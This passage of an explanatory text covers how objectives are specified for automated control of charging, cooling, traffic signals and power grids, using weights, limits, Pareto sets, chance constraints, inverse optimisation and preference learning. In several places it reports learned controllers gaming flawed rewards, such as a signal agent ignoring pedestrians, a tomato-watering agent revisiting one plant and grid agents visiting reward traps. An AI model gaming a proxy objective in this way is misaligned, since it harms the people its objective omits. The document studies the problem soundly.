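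Suppose ten cars on one street each need 14 kWh and have 7 kW chargers. If all the drivers plug in at six in the evening, the cars draw 70 kW for two hours. If every car waits for a cheap tariff that starts at midnight, they draw the same 70 kW then. A program that spreads the charging evenly from ten at night until six in the morning needs only 17.5 kW. But it can meet its target and still leave a driver who has to go to hospital at two in the morning with only half the expected charge.

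*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a Canadian field experiment in which cheaper night-time electricity moved charging out of the evening but created new, larger peaks when many cars started charging together. Central management avoided these peaks, and drivers tolerated it well. That is encouraging for routine journeys, but average satisfaction is weak evidence about rare emergencies.

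One protection is to charge every car to a minimum level immediately and manage only the charging above that level. Home-battery programmes already use such a minimum. Chen and colleagues report that Tesla lets owners set a level below which it will not discharge their batteries, and that another company, Base Power, keeps at least 20% in reserve for each home.

### Learned control of cooling

Commercial cooling is one of the few areas where learned controllers have run real equipment for long periods. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that following its system's recommendations had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly, with average savings of about 30%. Besides giving the system an objective, Google's staff wrote a list of safety limits. Software checked every action against the list, and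 the local control system then checked it again. Staff also restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, and they could return to the ordinary controls at any time.

DeepMind and Google then tried reinforcement learning in other companies' buildings, with the equipment maker Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, and lists staying within constraints as one of the main difficulties. In 2024 Meta reported that a learned controller in a data-centre pilot had cut supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%.

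This approach suits data centres because servers' requirements are easy to state as limits on temperature and humidity. Office occupants' comfort is harder to specify. If the reward counts only the cooling plant's energy use, their comfort depends on limits such as a maximum chilled-water temperature, which may protect the average room but still leave a sunny corner office too hot.

### Traffic signals and pedestrians

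A traffic signal controller can stop serving people altogether if its objective leaves them out. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) compared several vehicle-based rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester. The simulation left out the stage in which all the pedestrian crossings turn green. The best reward, based on average speed and adjusted for demand, gave an average wait of 6.1 seconds per vehicle in normal traffic.

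Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, then added pedestrians to the same junction. Each reward had the form

*R* = *aR*ᵛ + *bR*ᵖ, with *a* + *b* = 1

where *R*ᵛ scores the service to vehicles and *R*ᵖ the service to pedestrians. They tested 30 versions. Delay rewards penalise the time that vehicles lose by travelling below the maximum speed and the time that pedestrians spend waiting. Throughput rewards count how many of each get through.

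| Reward, in normal traffic | Average wait, vehicles | Average wait, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 s | 850 s |
| Delay, 95% weight on pedestrians | 7.9 s | 26 s |
| Throughput, equal weights | 18.7 s | 24 s |
| Throughput, 95% weight on pedestrians | 26.3 s | 101 s |
| Queue length | 7.9 s | 16 s |
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 8.2 s | 15 s |
| Conventional signals triggered by vehicles | 10.6 s | 38 s |

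With equal weights, the delay reward produced one of the shortest waits for vehicles but a 14-minute wait for pedestrians. The agent had in effect learned to ignore pedestrians, since each simulation lasted 30 minutes and people arriving at a steady rate would wait 15 minutes on average if the crossing never turned green.

The weights alone probably do not explain this. Moving to a 95% weight on pedestrians added 1.5 seconds to each vehicle's wait and cut each pedestrian's by 823 seconds. At 1,714 vehicles an hour, the change would reduce total waiting time even if only four pedestrians used the junction each hour. Unless there were almost no pedestrians, the agent had missed a policy that would have scored better on roughly the objective it was given. It may have undervalued later effects, since stopping traffic delays vehicles immediately and the benefit to pedestrians builds up later.

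With the throughput reward, a larger weight made both vehicles and pedestrians wait longer. The rewards based on queues and average speed worked well without adjusting the weights. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest this is because these rewards measure the situation at one moment, while delays and waiting times keep growing. Average speed had led cars to block a ramp in the merging experiments, but it was among the best measures here once the reward also counted pedestrians. With this reward, serving pedestrians added about two seconds to the average vehicle's wait compared with the earlier study.

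These figures come from the best of ten simulated training runs for each reward. The researchers report that some of the agents have since controlled traffic at the real junction. The simulated signal controller enforced minimum green times and safe gaps between stages, but did not limit how long the agent could extend a green light for cars. A maximum wait for pedestrians would have prevented the worst result, whatever the reward's weights. Few people on a real street would wait 14 minutes at a red light, and the reward did not measure the danger to those who crossed anyway.

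The agent also had limited information about pedestrians. It received a signal showing whether someone had pressed the crossing button, which was the same for one person as for a class of schoolchildren. The agent would not detect a blind pedestrian who could not find the button.

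## Specifying objectives with limits, rankings and several goals

At the simulated junction in Greater Manchester, changing the weights in the reward cut pedestrians' average wait from 14 minutes to 26 seconds. A designer with several aims can also turn some of them into limits, rank them, or have the software list several plans for a person to choose from. These methods can lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the facts.

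### One choice between three plans

Suppose a grid operator has three plans for tomorrow evening. Each plan's loading figure is the highest load on any line after the worst single failure, as a percentage of that line's limit.

| Plan | Worst loading | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 104% | £10,000 |
| B | 98% | £20,000 |
| C | 95% | £40,000 |

A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. If each percentage point of loading counts as £1,000, the totals are £114,000 for A, £118,000 for B and £135,000 for C, so the program picks A. At £3,000 per point it picks B, and at £10,000 it picks C.

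With a hard limit, the operator could ask for the cheapest plan that keeps loading at or below 100%, which is B.

A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, compares plans on the most important aim and uses the next aim only to break ties. If loading comes first, the program picks C, whatever it costs.

A Pareto set contains every plan that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Here the set contains all three plans, so the operator has to choose between them. A fourth plan with a loading of 99% and a cost of £25,000 would not be in the set, because B is better on both measures.

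### Drawbacks of each method

Whoever sets the weight at £1,000 or £3,000 decides how much money an overload is worth, although it may look like a technical setting. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool from Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany. The tool's basic penalty is the total overload in megawatts, plus 50 for each line that a single failure would overload and 200 for each line that is overloaded in normal operation. Suppose that after a failure, one layout would leave a single line 300 MW over its limit and another would leave four lines 50 MW over. Their penalties are 350 and 400, so the tool chooses the layout with the single large overload. Without the 50 points per line, it would choose the layout with four smaller ones. These weights mattered less in the tool's test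 cases, where overloads ran into thousands of megawatts. Westerbeck and colleagues expect the formula to change as operators evaluate it.

Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. If plan B cost £35,000, it would still be in the Pareto set, since A has a higher loading and C costs more. But no weight would make B the best choice, because it would beat A only if a point of loading counted for more than about £4,170, and beat C only if a point counted for less than about £1,670.

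Hard limits can leave no feasible plan. If the limit were 94%, the operator would have to reject all three plans, and the program would not show which was least bad. A hard limit also doesn't account for how far a plan is from the limit. If the limit were 100%, the operator would have to reject a plan at 100.1% but could accept one at 99.9%, however much their costs differed.

A strict ranking ignores even very large gains on a lower-priority aim. If C's loading were 97.9%, the program would still choose it over B and spend an extra £20,000 for an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point. A designer can reduce this problem by treating small differences as ties, or by ranking plans first on whether they stay within the limit and then on cost, which here selects B.

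A designer who uses a Pareto set doesn't have to choose weights in advance, but somebody still has to choose a plan from the set. The set reflects only the objectives the designer included, and it can be too large for anyone to read.

Designers can combine the methods. Westerbeck and colleagues use a weighted sum for overloads, but they found it hard to assign a weight to the risk of running the grid in an unusual layout. Their tool therefore keeps the best layout it finds for each amount of switching and leaves that trade-off to the operators.

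### Limits when the forecast may be wrong

A plan that respects every limit under the forecast may break one when the wind changes. A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with at least a chosen probability:

P(flow ≤ *F*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

where *F* is the line's limit and *ε* is the accepted risk of exceeding it. If the errors in the predicted flow follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, this is equivalent to

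planned flow + *zσ* ≤ *F*

where *z* depends on *ε*. For a 100 MW line with *σ* = 5 MW, a 5% risk allows a planned flow of 91.8 MW, a 1% risk allows 88.4 MW and a 0.1% risk allows 84.5 MW. The unused capacity is a safety margin.

Roald and Andersson (2017), in *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, found that holding the risk of violating each limit to 1% raised generation costs by about 2% to 9% on four test grids. They also tested the smallest grid with errors from Austrian records, which were not normally distributed. The limit violated most often was violated in 1.4% to 2% of cases, close to the target. But at least one limit was violated in 7% to 9% of cases, because the 1% applied to each limit separately. If eight limits each have an independent 1% chance of being violated, at least one will be violated 7.7% of the time.

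A chance constraint also does not account for the size of a violation, so an overload of 1 MW counts the same as one of 50 MW. Roald and Andersson suggest controlling the size directly if it matters.

The guarantee depends on the models of the errors and the grid. *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) reports that two lines exceeded their limits in 0.1% and 0.7% of cases, although the target was 0.01%, because the method used a linear approximation of the physics. Approximations can work well, however. In a test reported in *Efficient Multi-Market Scheduling of Virtual Power Plants via Spectral Representation of Uncertainty* (2026), only 31 of 161,613 constraints failed more than 5% of the time, and the worst failed 5.17% of the time. Engineers who don't trust a single distribution can require the limit to hold for a family of distributions, but *Chance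 Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) warns that the resulting plans may be too cautious and expensive.

A newer method doesn't assume any particular distribution. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of possible wind outputs and requires the schedule to work for all of them. A larger set usually makes the schedule safer and more expensive. Engineers often make the set large enough to contain the actual output 95% of the time, but this is overcautious because a schedule can also work for some outputs outside the set. Stratigakos and colleagues instead test sets of different sizes on past cases and count how often the resulting schedule would have broken a limit. With 1,500 past cases, a 5% target would allow 75 violations, but they accept the smallest set that leads to at most 74, to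 allow for the limited sample.

Enlarging the set can occasionally cause a violation, because the schedule changes too. The method therefore counts a case as a violation at a given size if it breaks a limit at that size or any larger one. On a small test grid, reliability exceeded its targets by an average of 4.0 percentage points when the sets were sized this way, compared with 8.5 for the usual method, and costs were generally lower.

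The method guarantees that the probability of a new case breaking any of the limits is at most 5%. This is an average over all conditions, so the risk may be higher on an especially windy evening. The guarantee also assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. A change of season or a new wind farm could violate this assumption, and Stratigakos and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly.

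In a few windy cases on a larger test grid, no schedule met every limit even with a perfect forecast, so they let the program reduce wind output. Some of the largest sets also left no feasible schedule, so they let the program exceed the limits for a heavy penalty, which in effect turned the hard limits into a weighted sum. They acknowledge that this may invalidate the guarantee, although it happened in only a few cases.

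The level of risk to accept is a value judgement and does not follow from the physics of the grid. According to Roald and Andersson, Swissgrid accepted at most a 0.1% risk of buying insufficient reserves. *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* justifies a 99.5% threshold for minimum reserves in the Nordic countries as "balancing ambition and system reliability".

### Limits on learned controllers

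In the RL2Grid tests, agents trained with a penalty for violations often committed more violations than they were allowed. Such a penalty controls only the average number of violations, and only if training succeeds and the real grid behaves like the simulated one.

A designer can give a firmer guarantee by removing forbidden actions from the agent's list of options. Researchers from TenneT and the company enliteAI did this in a planner for the Dutch grid, described in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025). They restricted their agents to about 100,000 layouts, each of which changes at most three substations, so the agents could not change more than three, whatever they had learned.

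This works only for limits that depend on the action alone. Line loads also depend on demand and generation, so a list of permitted layouts cannot guarantee that lines stay within their limits. The planner found a plan without overloads for all 31 test days from the same period as its training data, but for just over three-quarters of 181 later days.

### A separate checker

Another safeguard is a separate program that tests each proposed action and blocks any that fail. Its tests do not depend on how the optimiser or agent chose the action, so engineers can replace either without rewriting the program.

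The Elia tool works this way. Its optimiser uses a linear approximation that can score tens of thousands of layouts per second but ignores voltage. A separate program then tests the most promising layouts with the full equations. It first checks them against the 20 equipment failures that looked worst in the approximation, discards layouts that do badly, and checks the rest against the complete list of failures. In one test case, 133 layouts passed. Layouts could pass without removing every overload because operators plan redispatch afterwards.

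A pass means only that the layout met the checker's tests for the forecast and failures it used. The Elia checker does not test short-circuit currents or whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a disturbance, so operators must check these where necessary. If the optimiser and the checker use the same wrong forecast, the checker will not reveal the error.

The designer must also decide what happens when the checker blocks every action. If this happens the evening before, operators can keep the usual layout and arrange redispatch. If a line will disconnect in ten minutes, doing nothing may be as dangerous as the blocked action.

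### How the GridOptions tool works

TenneT's *GridOptions tool* uses all four methods of combining goals. It covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where developers want to connect many solar parks. In the evening, it looks for a strategy for the next day, meaning a layout for each hour. It tries to minimise five quantities:

- the highest line load in normal operation
- the highest line load after a single failure
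- the number of times in the day when operators have to switch anything
- the number of open busbar couplers, which are switches that join two busbars in a substation
- the amount of switching needed to move from one layout to the next.

The tool works in five steps:

1. It calculates the line loads for every candidate layout in every hour, using a fast linear approximation. It first removes layouts that open more than three couplers, leave fewer than two lines or transformers on a busbar, or would let a single failure isolate part of the grid.
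2. It keeps only layouts within the security limits and selects those that stay within them for the most consecutive hours. It starts with the longest-lasting layout, then repeatedly looks for one to cover the hour with the fewest options. Line loads and open couplers serve only to break ties. TenneT calls this "Tetris selection", and it combines hard limits with a strict ranking.
3. It draws many random sets of weights for the five objectives. For each set, it finds the strategies with the lowest weighted sums. It also adds every strategy that keeps one layout all day.
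4. It groups the strategies by the substations they change. From each group it takes the best strategy for each objective, the best on average and a few with the least switching. This usually leaves 20 to 30 strategies for the day.
5. It tests these with the full equations, in the same simulator that TenneT uses in its operations, and displays the results.

Step 3 treats the day as a map. Each point is a layout at a certain hour, and each link from one hour to the next has a penalty. A standard shortest-path method (Dijkstra's algorithm) can then find the route through the day with the lowest total penalty. Suppose layout X has a load of 80% in the morning and 98% in the evening, while layout Y has 90% at both times. If each percentage point of load adds 1 to the penalty and a switch adds 5, starting with X and switching to Y gives 80 + 90 + 5 = 175, compared with 178 for keeping X and 180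 for keeping Y. If a switch adds 10, keeping X has the lowest total.

Operators see a table showing each strategy's line loads and switching hour by hour, with warnings in yellow and red. They can open a strategy to see which lines a failure would overload and which switches they would have to change. The operators choose the strategy, and the tool carries out no switching, as Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues report in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025).

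### Results and missing plans

Simple strategies from the GridOptions tool often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20% compared with leaving the grid layout unchanged. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved congestion at several hours of the day. TenneT also reports a "significant improvement" over the strategies operators already knew, but gives no figure, so it is unclear how much the tool adds to operators' experience.

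El Manyari and colleagues compared their learned planner for the same problem in more detail with a set of known operator strategies. The planner kept line loads within limits on more of the later days than those strategies did. But each strategy used one fixed layout all day, so the test does not show that the planner would beat an experienced engineer who adapts to the forecast.

At first, TenneT tested a fixed shortlist of strategies against each day's forecast. It did not give operators new strategies every day because the calculations took too long and operators need time to understand an unfamiliar strategy before they can use it safely. TenneT planned to update the list about once a month, after reviewing new strategies with the operators.

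Random weights may miss some good strategies, as the version of plan B that cost £35,000 shows. Keeping several strategies for each set of weights helps, because that plan comes second when a point of loading counts as £1,000. But the tool isn't guaranteed to find every useful compromise.

Groeneveld and colleagues, some of whom work for TenneT, developed a method that finds every trade-off within fixed bounds on switching and for the layouts they considered. It groups consecutive hours with the same layout into blocks, which greatly reduces the number of combinations. They tested it on one highly congested day with four objectives: the highest load after a failure, the number of open couplers, the number of switches and the hours spent away from the usual layout. Once the line loads were available, the method found 83 distinct trade-offs in less than three minutes.

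Some of these plans avoided all overloads, but only by keeping the grid out of its usual layout all day. Groeneveld and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines good plans. Its best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs in 30 minutes, and no version found a plan without overloads. An operator who saw only those results might have concluded that the day required expensive redispatch. The study did not compare either method directly with the GridOptions tool.

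### Customers in the option set

The 83 trade-offs correspond to about 164 million different plans. Plans with the same four scores can differ in many other ways, and the objectives give no basis for choosing between them. Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that they included no measure of the risk of failing to meet demand.

The GridOptions tool likewise scores line flows and switching, with no term for particular customers. It would give equal scores to two strategies with the same line loads and switching, even if one left a hospital on a busbar with two lines and the other left it on a busbar with five. Its rule that each busbar must have at least two lines or transformers gives every customer the same minimum protection. An operator who knows the area might notice the difference if both strategies were among the 20 to 30 on the screen.

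### An order of work

Designers can avoid many of these problems by discussing people before formulas. For the block of flats, they could work in this order:

1. **Name the people affected.** They include residents who are at home all day, residents who are out until nine, the landlord and anyone else who shares the supply cable.
2. **List their purposes.** Residents may want a warm bedroom, dry walls and a bill they can pay. The list should come before any discussion of what the meters record, because otherwise it will tend to include only what is easy to measure.
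3. **Choose a measure for each purpose.** The temperature of the coldest room is better than the average for the building, and the highest bill may matter more than the total. If a purpose has no measure, the designers should record the gap.
4. **Set floors.** Hard limits suit outcomes that nobody should have to accept, such as a flat at 14°C, and weights suit differences that people are willing to trade. The designers must also decide what gives way if the limits conflict. If keeping every flat at 18°C takes 320 kW and the cable can carry only 300 kW, no schedule satisfies both limits. A ranking could then protect flats with babies or ill residents first and divide the shortfall among the others.
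5. **Test what the optimum does to the measures left out.** The designers should run the optimiser at full strength on a simulated winter and compare the results with the way the building runs now. They should look at everything that the objective omits, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that those quantities will fall as far as they can. They should also vary the weights. If a small change produces a very different schedule, the people who will live with the result should help to choose.

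For a switching plan, the last step could be as simple as listing how many lines still supply each hospital under the best-scoring strategy. A rough model of how quickly each flat loses heat would have predicted the cold top floor before the software controlled any pumps.

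## Learning objectives from operators and the public

A landlord may not be able to say how many pounds a degree of warmth is worth, and an engineer may not know how much weight to give an overload, but both make such trade-offs all the time. A designer can try to infer the weights from their past decisions, or ask them and the people they serve.

### Inferring an objective from past decisions

Ordinary optimisation starts with an objective and finds the best decision. Inverse optimisation starts with decisions and looks for an objective under which they would have been the best. In the notation of Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, the task is to find a *θ* such that

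*f*(*x*ᵢ, *θ*) ≤ *f*(*x*, *θ*) for every alternative *x* that was available on occasion *i*

where *x*ᵢ is what the person chose, *f* is the objective to minimise and *θ* is the unknown part of it, such as a weight.

Suppose an engineer minimises cost plus *w* pounds for each percentage point of load on the busiest line. One evening the engineer can choose plan A, which costs £10,000 and loads the line to 98%, or plan B, which costs £14,000 and loads it to 94%. If the engineer picks B, then 14,000 + 94*w* ≤ 10,000 + 98*w*, so *w* is at least £1,000. On another evening the engineer accepts three extra points of load to save £9,000, so *w* is at most £3,000. Both choices are consistent with any *w* from £1,000 to £3,000.

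Real decisions rarely all fit a single weight. If the engineer later accepts four extra points to save only £2,000, *w* can be at most £500, and no weight fits all three evenings. The program then looks for the weight with the smallest total misfit, measured, for example, by adding up how much worse each decision scores than the best alternative.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to an expert's sequences of actions and infers a reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, if the reward is always zero, any behaviour is optimal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, required the expert's total reward to exceed that of every alternative by a margin. This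 rules out the zero reward, but the selected function may not be the one the expert had in mind.

### Delivery drivers and Italian households

Experienced delivery drivers often ignore the fastest route because they know where they can park and which streets are too narrow. In 2021 Amazon released 6,112 of these drivers' routes from five American metropolitan areas and challenged researchers to predict how drivers would handle 3,072 others. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) later tackled the same problem in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*. They treated each route as the driver's solution to a shortest-tour problem with unknown weights for moving between zones of the city, and searched for weights that would reproduce the routes. Their model scored 0.0302, where lower means closer to the drivers' own routes, and would have ranked second against the 48 finalists.

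The score measures only resemblance. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues ignored the promised delivery times, because drivers usually met them easily and including them hardly affected the score. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the challenge also left out the total cost of a route, one of the industry's main concerns.

In power systems, researchers have used inverse optimisation mostly for prediction. *Inferring behind-the-meter demand components from net load via inverse optimization* (2024) reports that the method can beat machine learning when data are scarce and people are plausibly optimising something.

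Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Italian smart-meter data from the summers of 2021 to 2023, which included the surge in European energy prices. They sorted households into 11 groups and trained a pair of neural networks for each of four groups. In each pair, one network generated patterns of electricity use, and the other learned to tell them from real ones and supplied the reward function.

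In the group that used the most electricity, an estimated 62% of households had air conditioning. The inferred reward favoured much less electricity use in hot weather in 2022 than in 2021, and part of the change lasted into 2023. The group's average demand fell from 0.337 kW to 0.285 kW over the two years. A controller using this reward would cool these homes less, whether the residents had come to like warmer rooms or were worried about the bill.

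Cofler and colleagues say that the reward function is not a direct measure of preferences, since other reward functions could explain the same data. In their results, for example, a low-consumption urban group barely responded to heat in any year. The researchers suggest that the urban environment and tight budgets left the group little room to adapt. But the group lived in the areas with the highest incomes, so the budget explanation is uncertain, and the reward function cannot show whether it is correct.

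### Inheriting habits and old targets

The engineer who paid £4,000 extra for plan B may have done so because a manager was counting overload alarms that month, or because a switch needed for plan A was broken. The program has no data on either, so it infers that the engineer strongly dislikes loaded lines. Similarly, if a control room has always cut off the same district first, a program trained on its records will give that district's supply a low weight.

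Sometimes the expert is a program. *HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management* (2025) describes a home energy controller that learns its reward from an optimiser's past decisions. If an optimiser's formula leaves out damp walls, its decisions contain no evidence that anyone cares about damp walls.

Designers still have good reasons to learn from experts. Of the 22 learned grid controllers that van der Sar and colleagues surveyed, eight imitate an expert, which speeds up training and helps when a suitable reward is hard to write. An inferred weight can also help describe engineers' priorities. If the records imply that engineers value a point of loading at £1,000 in one district and £3,000 in another, managers can ask why before anyone automates the difference.

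### Asking people to compare options

People who cannot put a number on warmth can usually say which of two evenings they would prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for such answers, assumes that each option has a hidden score *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and an option that leads by 1 has a 73% probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program fits the scores by finding the values that make people's answers most probable.

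Suppose 73% of residents prefer an evening at 19°C for £1.60 to one at 17°C for £1.20, but residents split evenly when the cheaper evening is at 18°C. If the score is *a* times the temperature minus *b* times the price in pounds, the first answer gives 2*a* − 0.4*b* = 1 and the second gives *a* − 0.4*b* = 0. So *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, which makes a degree worth 40p an evening. The landlord could use that figure in the heating formula, although the residents' answers also depend on what they can afford.

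### Repairing a written reward

Learning a whole reward function this way can take thousands of comparisons. In October 2025 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed starting from the reward that a designer has already written and using comparisons only to correct it. Each round has three steps:

1. The program trains a policy on the current reward.
2. People compare runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human driving.
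3. A neural network learns a correction, which the program adds to the original reward.

The training formula discourages changes to the written reward where it already agrees with people's choices. Where it disagrees, the formula favours lowering the score of the run people rejected over raising the score of the one they preferred. In the motorway example, if people prefer the merge, the correction should lower the blocked ramp's score from 28.6 to below the merge's 27. This kind of updating is based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but uses comparisons instead of measurements.

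The researchers tested the method on the merging task, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small game about watering tomatoes. The five baselines included learning a reward from scratch, other ways of correcting the written reward, and the penalty for unusual behaviour. In every setting except merging, the new method did statistically significantly better than each baseline in at least one round. In merging, it did about as well as learning from scratch in the first two rounds. Once comparisons had begun, no baseline did significantly better than the new method in any setting.

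Learning from scratch failed in the tomato game because people's comparisons produced a new proxy that was also flawed. Their choices favoured runs that visited more plants, so the program rewarded every visit, and the agent kept returning to a plant it had already watered.

A program, not a person, made these comparisons, using the true reward with some random error. The traffic task used 19 runs of each policy and compared every pair, for a total of 361 comparisons a round. A traffic engineer who spent a minute on each would need about six hours. People's answers may also be less reliable than the simulation assumed. In the tomato game, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise. At that level, the simulated judge was right only 75% of the time on a pair it had previously ranked correctly 90% of the time. The method also needs a reasonable starting reward. It failed to reach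 near-optimal performance when the researchers replaced the written reward with a random one.

*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses feedback from an AI model instead of people. This saves people's time, but the model's feedback then becomes another proxy for what road users want.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a written objective as a clue to its author's purpose. The program assumes that the designer chose a formula that worked well in the situations the designer had in mind. It then applies Bayes' rule:

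P(purpose | formula) ∝ P(formula | purpose) × P(purpose)

A purpose is more plausible if the written formula would have served it well in the situations its designer had in mind. In the original demonstration, the designer of a simulated robot had considered grass and dirt but not lava. Because the formula gave no evidence about whether lava was good or bad, a cautious robot went around it.

Suppose the landlord tested the heating software in April, when every flat stayed above 18°C after three hours without the pumps. The results are equally consistent with a landlord who cares only about the bill and one who also cares about warmth. On a freezing evening, turning down the pumps would save £40, but if the landlord also cares about warmth, the cold would do £100 of harm. A program that guards against the worse case leaves the pumps on, because a possible net loss of £60 is worse than no change.

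This works only if the program considers warmth as a possible purpose and can predict temperatures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but in their tests it did not. If the program is too cautious, it may also refuse every useful action that nobody has tried.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a simpler form of caution, which is to discount rewards that are uncertain. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

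*J* = *μ* / (1 + *λ*(*ασ*ₘ + *βσ*ₕ))

where *μ* is the action's estimated value, *σ*ₘ is the disagreement between several learned estimates and *σ*ₕ is the disagreement between people who rated the action. With Singha's settings (*λ* = 2, *α* = *β* = 0.5), an action worth 10 with a disagreement of 2 from each source scores 10/5 = 2. It therefore loses to an action that is certainly worth 3.

Singha tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that gave 4 points but worked against the true objective. In the last 100 episodes of training, a standard learner visited the traps about 4,290 times. Three more conservative methods did no better, with 4,301 to 4,367 visits. The new method made 274 visits, 93.6% fewer than the standard learner. In a smaller test, measuring the uncertainty without discounting for it barely reduced the visits.

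These figures are weak evidence for real systems. The three human raters were simulated, and Singha made one of them especially erratic at the traps, so their disagreement identified the traps. Real raters may all overlook the same cold bedroom and so not disagree about it. Singha's results are also inconsistent. For another test on a grid of the same size, Singha reports 10 visits instead of 274. On the smallest grid, the agent's true return of −4.0 is what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 suggests it went almost straight there.

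The formula also misranks losses, which matters for infrastructure, where objectives are often costs. Dividing a negative number by a larger divisor brings the result closer to zero, so an uncertain loss of 10 scores −2 and ranks above a certain loss of 3. A grid operator who used the formula unchanged would favour options whose harm is uncertain.

### Weights chosen by the public

Residents, passengers and customers can also help to set the objective before anyone trains a controller. In the WeBuildAI study (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and time since their last donation. A program learned a model of each person's choices, or participants could write their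 own rules. For each delivery, the system ranked the recipients using each person's model and combined the rankings. On past data, it chose recipients in needier areas than staff had, without increasing the average driving distance.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and on average they gave the charity's staff nearly half of the total weight. Food delivery is a small service, and the study does not show that the same procedure would work for a city's power supply.

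A larger case comes from Texas, though it concerned planning rather than automated control. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities held deliberative polls to meet a state requirement that they consult customers about the utilities' long-term plans. Each utility brought together a random sample of customers for a weekend of briefings and discussion, and surveyed them before and after. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths. Utilities that had planned mainly for the lowest cost added wind power to their plans. In 1999 the legislature required 2,000 MW of new renewable capacity by 2009.

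The polls were not the only cause of the law, since wind developers and environmental groups also wanted it. They do show that participants' answers depended on whether they were asked before or after studying the subject. A utility that had surveyed the same people only on their arrival would have given renewable energy a lower weight. The later answers were better informed, but most customers had not spent a weekend studying the subject, and some might have resented paying for what the participants concluded.

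Software can make it easier to act on such decisions. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) describes a traffic signal controller that takes the weights as an input and was tested in simulation at 13 junctions. A council with such a controller could raise the priority of buses after a consultation without training a new system, but it would still have to decide who may change the weights.

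### Combining conflicting preferences

Pooling everyone's comparisons into one score can hide a conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 residents always choose the cheaper evening and 40 always choose the warmer one. The Bradley-Terry model fits a lead of about 0.4 for the cheaper evening, the same as if every resident were nearly indifferent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such a score can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading one person's interests against another's. The score also depends on who answers. If the 40 residents who prefer warmth answer two questions each and the other 60 answer one, the warmer evening wins by 80 answers to 60.

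Designers can keep each person's ranking separate and openly choose the rule for combining them. Suppose three residents rank the cheap plan first, the balanced plan second and the warm plan third, while two rank the balanced plan first, the warm plan second and the cheap plan third. A vote on first choices selects the cheap plan. Under the Borda count, which WeBuildAI used, plans earn points by position. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, the balanced plan beats the cheap plan by 7 to 6.

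The rule for combining preferences also affects whether people answer honestly. If three residents want 17, 18 and 21°C and the landlord uses the average, the third can raise the setting from 18.7 to 19.7°C by asking for 24°C. With the median, the setting is 18°C whether the third resident asks for 21 or 24°C. But the median also ignores how badly that resident needs the heat, so a minimum temperature may have to be set before any vote.

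### Willingness and ability to pay

Willingness-to-pay surveys collect answers in pounds, so the answers are easy to add up and compare with the cost of a new power line. The usual objection is that the answers reflect income as well as need. A household that offers £20 to avoid an outage can outrank a family with a newborn baby that can afford only £5.

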